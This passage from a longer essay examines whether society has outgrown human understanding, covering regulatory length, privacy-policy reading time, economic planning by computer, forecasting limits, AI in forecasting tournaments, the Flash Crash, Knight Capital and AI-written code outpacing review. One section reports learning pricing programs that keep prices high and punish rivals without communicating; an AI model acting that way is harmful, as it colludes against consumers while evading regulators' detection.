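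A thousand people could also read the regulations in one working day if each read 107,000 words. Each person would know only their own share, but few people need to know all the regulations. The owner of a fishing boat needs to know the rules on fishing and safety at sea, but not those on aircraft engines.

Privacy policies are harder to divide up, because each internet user has to accept them personally. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how long it would take an American to read the policy of every website she visited in a year. The 75 most popular sites had policies of 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, that is about 10 minutes each. They estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so

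1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

This is about 40 minutes a day, when people spent an average of 72 minutes a day online. The researchers' range was 181 to 304 hours. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, but this doesn't match their own calculation.)

The number of sites is the least certain figure. The researchers had only weekly and monthly counts, and assumed that people keep finding new sites at a similar rate all year. If most people keep returning to the same sites, the total is too high. More recent evidence still suggests a heavy burden. Carnegie Mellon University describes how a *Washington Post* journalist counted the words in the policies for the apps on his phone and found nearly a million, which would take 69 hours to read.

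Understanding a policy well enough to answer questions about it can take longer than reading it straight through. McDonald and Cranor also asked 212 people to answer five questions about a policy they could skim. Finding the company's street address took about six minutes. Answering all five questions took a median of 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy, compared with the 10 minutes allowed for reading a typical policy.

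If all 221 million American internet users had read their policies, they would have spent 54 billion hours a year on it, or 244 hours each. Individuals cannot realistically check everything they agree to, but much of that time would be wasted because they would mostly be reading the same texts separately. One trustworthy reviewer could spend ten minutes on a policy and publish a rating for everyone.

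### Do longer laws mean a more complex society?

The Code of Federal Regulations grew from 22,877 pages in 1960 to 188,346 in 2021, according to *Chapter 4* of a survey by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation. The survey's 2026 edition, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), gives 190,627 pages, more than eight times the 1960 total but only 1.2 per cent more than the 2021 total.

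Page counts are a poor measure of complexity. The tariff schedule that Atreides cites has thousands of pages because it covers thousands of products, and a bicycle importer can look up the entry for bicycles. Replacing the list with a short formula based on weight, materials and country of origin would make the schedule much shorter but might make the importer's task harder.

Changes in length can be equally misleading. McLaughlin mentions a federal agency that deleted a whole part of the Code that contained only a cross-reference to other rules, which shortened the law without relieving anyone of a duty. Agencies can also reduce or increase the burden on companies without changing the text, by inspecting them less or more often. Even a repeal takes up space in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reg Stats* calls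 the Register's page count an imperfect but frequently cited measure of regulatory burden.

Cross-references are better evidence, because each one makes one section of the law depend on another. Coupette and colleagues counted words and cross-references in the federal law of the United States and Germany at the end of 1998 and 2019. The table shows the references between texts of the same kind.

| | Words, 1998 | Words, 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in references |
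|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 159% |
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 40% |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 41% |

American regulations had about 3.1 references per thousand words in 1998 and 4.1 in 2019, so they became more interconnected as well as longer. This supports the second premise, at least for written law. But Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of navigating the law grows more slowly than the number of references. Most sections receive few or no references, and the new ones point disproportionately to sections that were already prominent, so a lawyer who follows them keeps arriving at the same sections.

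The growth can also reverse. All the German counts fell between 2005 and 2006, probably because parliament passed eight acts to clear out old law.

None of this directly measures the complexity of society. A country may write more rules because its economy has become more intricate, or because it now writes down what people used to settle by custom. Coupette and colleagues describe the growth without trying to explain it. People have also become better able to deal with the rules, since a lawyer can now search the whole Code for a phrase in seconds. There is good evidence that the law has become longer and more interconnected, but nobody has shown that the interactions relevant to a typical decision have outgrown the combined capacity of people, organisations and their tools.

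### Acting without seeing the whole

No individual has ever assessed a whole society, although the third premise implies that leaders once understood the ones they governed. Past leaders knew far less than leaders do now. Before Great Britain held its first census in 1801, no government knew how many people lived there. A prime minister today receives monthly figures on jobs and prices. She may still grasp a smaller share of what matters than her predecessors did, because more things now depend on one another.

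Atreides considers even a moderately sized city too complex for people to optimise. Homer-Dixon uses an average city as an example of how much people manage. Every day it receives thousands of tons of food and fuel and tens of millions of litres of water, while its hospitals, schools and police forces do their work. Both can be right, because running a city adequately is much easier than running it as well as possible. Likewise, the flat-hunter finds somewhere to live without finding the best flat in the city.

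Dividing the work greatly reduces the number of interactions that any one person has to consider. Suppose an organisation of 1,000 people has teams of ten, with ten teams to a department and ten departments. There are 45 pairs of people in each team, 45 pairs of teams in each department and 45 pairs of departments:

100 × 45 + 10 × 45 + 45 = 4,995

That is a hundredth of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 people, and nobody has to deal with more than 45 pairs at once. This arrangement works only if people in different teams seldom affect one another except through their teams. Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems, from cells to companies, have strong interactions within their parts and weak ones between them.

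Prices allow people to coordinate without belonging to the same organisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a case against central economic planning. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular times and places, such as which lorry is half empty or which machine is idle, and often only the people on the spot have it.

Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. A mine may have closed, or someone may have found a profitable new use for the metal. Manufacturers don't need to know which, because in either case the price rises and those who can most easily do without tin use less of it. If a price is a whole number of dollars per ton between $20,000 and $30,000, it conveys at most 13.3 bits, an amount of information a typist could produce in under a second and a half. Atreides quotes Hayek's remark that the relevant data are "never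 for the whole society given to a single mind", but Hayek was explaining how an economy manages without such a mind.

Prices leave out costs that the buyer and seller don't pay. If a smelter's smoke makes the neighbours ill, the price of tin doesn't reflect their illness unless the law makes the smelter pay. Someone then has to assess the damage directly, at least well enough to set a tax or a limit.

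Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, challenges the first premise by arguing that considering more information can make a decision worse. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared methods of answering questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. One method, multiple regression, weighs all the clues. Another, called "take the best", checks the clues in order of reliability and uses only the first one that distinguishes the two schools. Across 20 data sets, regression was right 77 per cent of the time on the cases used to fit it, compared with 75 per cent for take the best. On new cases, take the best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent.

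The simple rule can do better than a complicated formula because every weight in the formula is an estimate, and with limited data some estimates mostly reflect chance. For example, to choose the theoretically best mix of 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 measures of how the returns vary alone and together. The economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) tested 14 such methods on seven sets of data, and none consistently beat putting an equal amount into each asset. They calculated that with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal investment.

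Simple rules do best when data are scarce or the future may differ from the past, which is true of many political decisions. But weather services have plentiful data and well-tested physics, and their enormous calculations easily beat rules of thumb. A person still needs to know enough to choose a suitable rule, and a machine could follow the same rule just as easily.

### When summaries fail

People who act on summaries depend on whoever prepares them. In the 2000s, for example, some websites displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, which certified sites that met its standards. The seal spared visitors from reading the privacy policies, but McDonald and Cranor cite a study that found companies with the seal typically protected privacy less than companies without it.

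Credit ratings failed on a much larger scale before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had combined thousands of home loans into securities, and investors relied on rating agencies to assess the risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that the agency Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

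The ratings depended heavily on how likely borrowers in different places were to default at the same time. Suppose a security loses money only if two groups of loans both go bad, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of a loss is 1 in 10,000 if the groups are independent, but 1 in 100 if they would only go bad together, in a nationwide fall in house prices. The agencies' computer models greatly underestimated this connection, and an investor who saw only the rating could not have known that.

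Other dangers came from the connections between institutions. Many banks insured their mortgage securities with the same company, AIG. Each bank could reasonably believe that it had passed on its risk, but AIG could not pay them all at once, and the US government had to rescue it. When Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming, a group of British economists and officials replied in 2009 that it was mainly "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". They wrote that individuals had often done their own jobs competently, but that nobody was responsible for the system as a whole.

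The 2008 financial crisis is the best evidence for the complexity argument, because division of labour and reliance on summaries helped cause it. But the most important risk the specialists missed was fairly simple. House prices could fall across the whole country, and many securities would then lose value together. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned in 2005 that the financial system was taking on hidden risks of this general kind, but many in his audience dismissed the warning. Incentives also played a part, since the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings.

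Tracing how the losses would spread from one institution to the next was much harder, because it required records of who had promised to pay whom, and no regulator had a complete set. Without them, a computer could not have traced the losses either. In 2010 Congress created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system and an office to collect the missing data.

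## Whether machines can assess what individuals cannot

If regulators had held complete records of who owed what to whom in 2008, a computer could have traced the losses from bank to bank far faster than the regulators could. Economists have argued for about a century over whether anyone could calculate a plan for a whole economy. In the 1930s, critics of socialism, including Hayek, objected that a planning board would have to solve thousands of equations at once. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that the board could find workable prices by trial and error. If people wanted 120 coats at the current price and factories offered 100, the board would raise the price. If coats piled up, the board would lower it.

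Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought the trial and error was no longer necessary because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now regarded the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age, but he accepted that some economies might have too many goods for any computer and would still need the market.

A computer may be unable to plan well because the calculation takes too long, information is missing, or people disagree about what the plan should achieve.

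### Dams or windmills

A small example from Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who defends planning, shows what a computer can add. *Calculation in-Natura, from Neurath to Kantorovich* (Cockshott, 2008) describes an imaginary economy with four fertile valleys and 104,000 workers. A dam produces 60,000 units of electricity but floods a valley that could grow 50,000 units of food. A windmill produces 500 units of electricity and takes up no farmland. The planners want as much food and household electricity as possible, in a ratio of three to one.

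Cockshott used linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered in the 1930s. It finds the best plan within given limits when outputs are proportional to inputs. The best plan had 541 windmills and no dams. With 52,000 workers, it had one dam and 159 windmills, and with 50,000 it had two dams and 23 windmills.

The reason is the labour each technology needs. It takes 120 windmills to match one dam, and they need 720 machines, while the dam needs 80. Each machine takes ten workers to build. Including the people who run the equipment, wind power needs 7,680 workers to supply the same electricity as a dam does with 900. When workers are scarce enough, saving that labour is worth losing a valley. A person can follow this explanation but would have trouble finding the best plan unaided, because land, labour, machines and electricity all affect one another.

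### The cost of calculation

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in the early 1980s, according to the economist Alec Nove. In a 1990 paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott described a program that balanced a simulated economy of about 3,700 industries in just over 320 seconds. His computer performed fewer than a million operations per second. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries, so he expected a supercomputer to handle all 12 million products about as quickly.

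Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell also calculated how long a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would need to work out the inputs for n = 10 million products:

| Method | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations by standard elimination | n³ = 10²¹ | 1.5 million years |
| Improving a guess over 20 rounds | 20n² = 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| The same, counting only the 100 or so inputs each product uses | 20 × 100 × n = 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |

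The last step saves so much time because most possible interactions don't exist. A shirt needs cloth and buttons but no ball bearings.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott's 1990 method only adds up the resources required by a plan that someone has already chosen. The method assumes a single way of making each product, so planners could not have used it to choose between dams and windmills. That choice requires linear programming, which takes much more computation.

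Shalizi had estimated how much more in an earlier essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. The best guarantee he knew of had the number of steps growing as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide. He generously supposed that a computer could handle 12 million of them in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the time becomes

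1 second × 1,000^3.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,000 years

Planners could save time by dividing the economy into parts and planning each one separately, but the parts compete for the same workers and materials. Shalizi points out that a processor that plans its own part and ignores the rest is much like a firm, and that the mismatches between such processors' plans are much like those in a market.

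The thousand-year estimate now looks far too long for at least some problems of this size. According to *D-PDLP* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of solver, the n^3.5 guarantee applies to interior-point methods, whose steps are hard to divide among many processors. First-order methods use simpler steps that many chips can share. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) report solving a problem with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 graphics chips.

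That problem was artificial, and each variable appeared in only about three constraints. The same program took over ten hours on a problem with 259 million variables but failed to solve one with 31.6 million. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how the variables are connected. Nobody has shown how hard a real national plan would be.

Linear programming also assumes that half a dam costs half as much and produces half the electricity. Real projects often have fixed costs, so planners have to decide whether to build them at all. A hundred yes-or-no decisions allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Checking them all at a trillion per second would take about 40 billion years. Good software can usually rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method does this quickly for every such problem. Faster computers are steadily reducing the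 cost of calculation, though more slowly for decisions of this kind.

### Information that nobody has recorded

Cockshott's program took the yield of a valley as given. In practice, planners have to get such figures from people who may have a reason to mislead them. If a factory could make 100 tractors a month but its manager reports 80 to get an easier target, the computer will base its plan on 80, however well it calculates. Shalizi sees no good mathematical way of dealing with such lies.

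Much of the local knowledge that Hayek described is also hard to write down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI could turn this know-how into records that a head office can use, and increase how much information the head office can process. For example, a dispatcher may know from experience which customers tolerate a late delivery, and a model trained on her messages might learn most of this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and consider the early evidence largely consistent with this.

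Some knowledge does not exist until people act. Nobody knows how many people will pay $900 for a new kind of bicycle until a shop offers it, and the customers themselves may be unsure. A computer can analyse past sales and design a good trial, but it cannot determine the answer before the trial is run. An essay in Khaleej Times quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and concludes that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. That conclusion holds for the demand for a bicycle no one has yet seen, but it is too strong for the dispatcher's knowledge, which leaves traces in what she writes and does.

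Simulations can hide this obstacle by supplying the information. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with a simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. On a scale that combines unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. But the planner received the full table of which sectors supply which, while the market's firms didn't use it. In one typical run, 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not establish that planning works better.

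### What the plan should achieve

The ratio of three units of food to one of electricity was also an input to the calculation. A different ratio would give a different best plan, and the program cannot determine which ratio to use. Kantorovich likewise took the proportions of goods that planners wanted as given.

Planning a whole economy would require someone to weigh millions of goods against one another. Shalizi argues that no single person, not even a dictator, could have real preferences about all of them. Citizens could vote on summaries of competing plans, but officials would still have to fill in the details, which also involve choices about whose needs matter. Markets don't avoid the problem, because they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

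Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner even with only three options. Suppose a third of a valley's residents prefer a dam to windmills and windmills to building nothing. Another third prefer windmills, then building nothing, then a dam. The rest prefer building nothing, then a dam, then windmills. Two-thirds prefer a dam to windmills, two-thirds prefer windmills to building nothing, and two-thirds prefer building nothing to a dam, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

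With more computing, residents can learn what each option would cost and who would lose by it, and some may change their minds as a result. They would still have to decide for themselves how to weigh a flooded village against cheaper electricity.

### Does complexity grow faster than computing?

Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies societies, argues that computers will fall further behind the complexity of networked systems. In his view, processing power grows exponentially, but the amount of data grows faster, and complexity grows faster still because each new connection multiplies the possible combinations. He therefore favours local coordination over central control.

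Helbing has written that the amount of data doubles every year. Processing power doubles every 18 months, according to a common version of Moore's law. At these rates, after nine years there would be 512 times as much data but only 64 times as much processing power, so the share of data that computers could analyse would fall to an eighth of what it was.

The evidence for these rates is weak. The research firm IDC estimated that the world created 33 zettabytes (33 × 10²¹ bytes) of data in 2018 and projected 175 zettabytes for 2025, a figure that Atreides also cites. At that rate, the amount created each year would double about every three years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the combined computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. Much data is also irrelevant to any particular decision, as with the television static.

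Nobody has measured the growth of systemic complexity. If it means the number of possible combinations, Helbing is right that it outgrows any computer, since every additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number. But the combinations that matter may grow much more slowly. The number of cross-references in American federal regulations, one of the few measures of real connections, doubled in about 15 years. Law is only one part of society, but these connections grew far more slowly than computing.

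### How far ahead anyone can predict

Judging a policy means predicting its effects, and some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows the equations that govern them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

Here e is the starting error and E is the largest error the user can accept. Halving the starting error adds only d days to the forecast.

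The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing the errors in today's starting measurements by a factor of ten would extend daily weather forecasts by up to five days, which corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half. At that rate, ten extra days would require measurements 100 times as precise, and thirty extra days would require a million times the precision. Even that precision would not give thirty extra days in reality, because errors in the smallest air movements grow faster than those in large ones, which seems to limit daily forecasts to about two weeks. Averages can remain predictable for much longer. For example, anyone can forecast that London will be warmer next July than next January.

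No agreed equations describe how societies behave, so nobody can calculate a similar limit for politics. Forecasting societies is also difficult because people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. Suppose 900 drivers would take the motorway if they heard no forecast, and one driver stays away for every two the forecast predicts. If a traffic service predicts 900 drivers, 450 stay away and the forecast is wrong. If it predicts 600 drivers, 300 stay away and 600 turn up, as predicted.

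Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecast can often account for people's reactions to it and still come true. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and they may react differently once they learn that the forecast already accounts for their reactions.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI systems have become good at predicting certain social and political events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be available to them. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates others from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

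ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster would get these scores by always giving the eventual outcome a probability of about 72 per cent and 68 per cent respectively. Language models had already overtaken the general public. If they continued to improve at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028.

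AI systems also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a public forecasting website. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and an AI system has since won one of the cups. The results of a single tournament depend a good deal on luck. The summer 2025 cup had about 60 questions. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next, the average difference over the tournament is uncertain by about 0.15/√60, or 0.02, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

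### From forecasts to policies

A good forecast is directly useful when the decision doesn't affect the event. A city that learns there is a 30 per cent chance of a flood can decide how many pumps to hire, and hiring them won't change the rainfall.

A minister considering a higher fuel tax needs to know what would happen with and without it. Only one of these will occur, so nobody can score the prediction about the other. Questions in forecasting tournaments also tend to have answers within weeks or months, whereas a fuel tax may affect where people live for decades.

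An accurate forecast can even lead to the wrong policy. Central banks often cut interest rates because they expect a recession. So a forecaster may be right that a recession is more likely if the bank cuts rates next month than if it doesn't, because a cut would suggest that the bank had seen bad news. But the cut itself may make the recession less likely. A banker who read the forecast as a prediction of the cut's effects would leave rates alone and make matters worse.

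Experiments can separate cause from coincidence. For example, a government could introduce a job-training scheme in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the rest. AI could help design the trial and analyse the results, but the government would still have to run it, and governments can't assign wars or new constitutions at random. Success in forecasting tournaments is therefore good evidence that AI can estimate how likely events are, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which policy would work best.

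### Programs that react to one another

Using machines to manage complexity can also add to it. If 1,000 people each start using an automated agent that can interact with every person and every other agent, the number of possible pairs rises from 499,500 to 1,999,000. Most of these pairs will never matter, but a few can cause trouble that nobody would notice by checking each agent separately.

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, so as to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, perhaps because the seller didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made sense by itself. Together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round:

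0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed.

Programs that learn can also arrive at a harmful combination of actions that nobody programmed. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price. They did this without exchanging any messages, so a regulator would have found no agreement between the sellers.

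More computing can help here, because regulators can run programs together in a simulation before sellers use them. Regulators would need access to the programs and some idea of which ones will interact. Simple limits require less knowledge. A maximum price in either bookseller's program would have stopped the price increases, even if the person who set it knew nothing about the other program.

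## Machine decisions faster than people can follow

The two booksellers' programs took weeks to push a price into the millions, so either seller had time to step in. Many automated processes are too fast for that. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was already worried about this in the 1950s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that even a machine no more intelligent than people might act so fast that they understood what it was doing only long after it had finished, when criticising it no longer helped.

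An off switch is useful only if the person knows when to use it. Wiener compared lacking this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand because he can't feel where his legs are. Speed isn't the only cause of such ignorance. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until its owner is bankrupt, because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

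### Why speed pays

Sandberg gives several reasons why people keep paying to make automated processes faster. The simplest is that faster machines produce more. A laboratory machine that tests a blood sample in one minute instead of ten can test ten times as many samples in a day.

A second reason is timeliness. Japan's earthquake warning system detects the first tremors and stops trains before the strong shaking reaches them. A small gain in speed can determine whether the warning arrives in time. Once a system is fast enough, further gains may matter little. For example, computers could plan a car journey within a minute in the 1990s, and drivers have had little use for a faster answer since.

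Competition is different because each side needs to be faster than its rivals, so no fixed speed is enough. If two traders see the same news, the one who acts first takes most of the profit. Sandberg cites a claim that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. But a trader who cuts her delay from five milliseconds to four gains no advantage over a rival who cuts his to three. Both may keep spending on speed long after it stops benefiting anyone else.

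A faster process is harder to control unless its controller also becomes faster. Suppose a pilot tries to keep a boat on a straight line. Once a second, he moves it sideways by the distance it seems to be off course. The boat starts one metre too far to the right. If he can see its current position, one correction is enough. If he sees where it was a second ago, he corrects an error he has already fixed, and the boat swings between one metre right and one metre left forever. If his information is two seconds old, the swings grow, and after eight seconds the boat is four metres off course.

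A two-second delay would be harmless if the boat needed correcting only once a minute, because the effect of a delay depends on the controller's speed relative to the process. Sandberg calls a difference between the two speeds a cybernetic gap. The gap widens if only the process speeds up, but stays the same if both speed up equally.

### Airbags

An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to inflate the bag. A nerve signal from the driver's foot would barely reach her brain in that time, so no person can approve the decision. Hardly anyone objects to leaving it to the machine.

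One reason is that the decision is narrow. The unit chooses between two actions, the sensors can measure the necessary information in the time available, and everyone agrees that the aim is to protect the people in the car. Engineers chose the rule in advance and could test it in crash tests.

Engineers still got the design of early airbags partly wrong. American regulators estimated that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children or small adults. Nearly all of these deaths occurred in cars made before 1998, when manufacturers began to fit less forceful airbags. Nobody could correct an airbag during a crash, but engineers could study the crashes and change the design for later cars. Sandberg observes that societies often combine fast and slow layers in this way. Policies change quickly, laws more slowly and constitutions more slowly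 still, and each slower layer can regulate the faster one as long as the difference in speed doesn't grow too large.

Open-ended decisions lack most of these advantages. A program that manages a company's investments has thousands of possible actions, its results depend on what other programs do, and its designers cannot stage a market crash to test it. Wiener advised that when nobody can interrupt a machine in time, people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. That is feasible for an airbag but harder for open-ended decisions, as with the bottle factory owner who mistakenly thought he wanted as many bottles as possible.

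### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent from the previous day fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate shares and futures in the United States, published the official report on the crash.

At 2:32 pm an investment company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program that set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

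That rule is sensible if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading that afternoon was between high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes the official summary, which found that in one 14-second period these firms traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Nine per cent of 27,000 is 2,430, so their trading could have caused the program to sell more than 2,000 extra contracts in the following minute, although they had taken only about 200 off the market.

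*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, found that the high-frequency traders traded the same way as on the three previous days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. Like the booksellers' pricing rules, their methods could be harmless in one setting and make matters worse in another.

The steepest part of the fall took about four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That is hundreds of times longer than a human reaction, and traders could easily see that prices were falling. Finding out why was much harder, and regulators with access to the trading records took almost five months to publish their explanation.

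### What a five-second pause did

At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment while the share market, which had no such pause, kept falling.

The timing of the sales supports CME Group's account that the pause caused the recovery. The investment company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It finished within 20 minutes of starting, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the remaining seven minutes or so. Prices rose during those minutes even though the program was selling faster than before. Still, one episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard.

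A five-second pause in trading lets orders accumulate, though it is too short for anyone to investigate a crash. Suppose someone wants to sell a share at any price. If the only buyer at that instant offers $45, the share sells for $45. If trading pauses for five seconds and other buyers offer $48 and $49, the seller gets $49. Without a pause, some American shares sold for a penny on the day of the Flash Crash, because the only offers left were ones nobody had expected to be used.

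Longer halts give people time to think. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except late in the afternoon. They close for the day if the fall reaches 20 per cent.

A halt also has to start at the right moment. Sandberg points out that a poor trigger will stop the market when nothing is wrong or miss a real danger, and that a safeguard against one kind of event can give people a false sense of security about others. The trigger can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and an early close after a 7 per cent fall. On the fourth day, investors rushed to sell before the market could close, and it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators dropped the rule that evening.

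### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a fault at the American trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to old code that the firm no longer used but had left in the program that sent out its orders. In late July staff installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened, some customers' orders activated the old code. The old code did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes the program sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

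The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. If an employee had needed five minutes to notice the problem, find the right colleague and agree to shut the program down, the delay would have cost about $50 million. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how the program kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause. The SEC's full order records that one attempted repair made matters worse, because staff removed the new code from the computers where it was working properly. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

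People had time to prevent all this. Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program. Nobody acted on them, partly because the firm had not designed them as warnings.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Making that comparison doesn't require understanding the fault. If the firm had set a limit of 100 outgoing orders for each customer's order, the program would have reached it in about 14 seconds at its average rate. A person could have chosen that limit months earlier and left a machine to apply it, since no person could have done so in time.

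### Price moves shorter than a reaction

Some price moves end before anyone could react. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a price falling at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same pattern upwards. For a $50 share, the move would have to exceed 40 cents.

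They found 18,520 such events, about 14 per trading day. Many lasted well under a second. In the experiments described earlier, a person needed about 0.8 seconds to press the key that matched one of eight lamps.

Johnson's team suggest that the shortest events happen because programs with little time can use only a little information, which leaves them few strategies to choose from. If 1,000 programs share ten strategies, about 100 follow each one, and those 100 may all sell at once. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon proposed a simpler cause in 2012. They examined the most volatile months of the same period and attributed the events mainly to a type of order, permitted by American trading rules, that sweeps through the available offers on several exchanges at once. A single large order of this kind could cause a crash without many programs selling together. Either way, people can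 only set rules before such events or repair the damage afterwards.

### Twice as much code to review

People can also lose track of work that isn't especially fast if there is too much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double engineers' output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

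The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He's team estimated that AI caused only part of this increase, multiplying a developer's output by about 1.5. The team compared developers' output before and after they started using the tools, and with that of colleagues in the same months. The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

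| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that no human reviewed therefore rose from about 11 to 99. The number that received a written comment also rose, from 39 to 65. People did more careful reviewing in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

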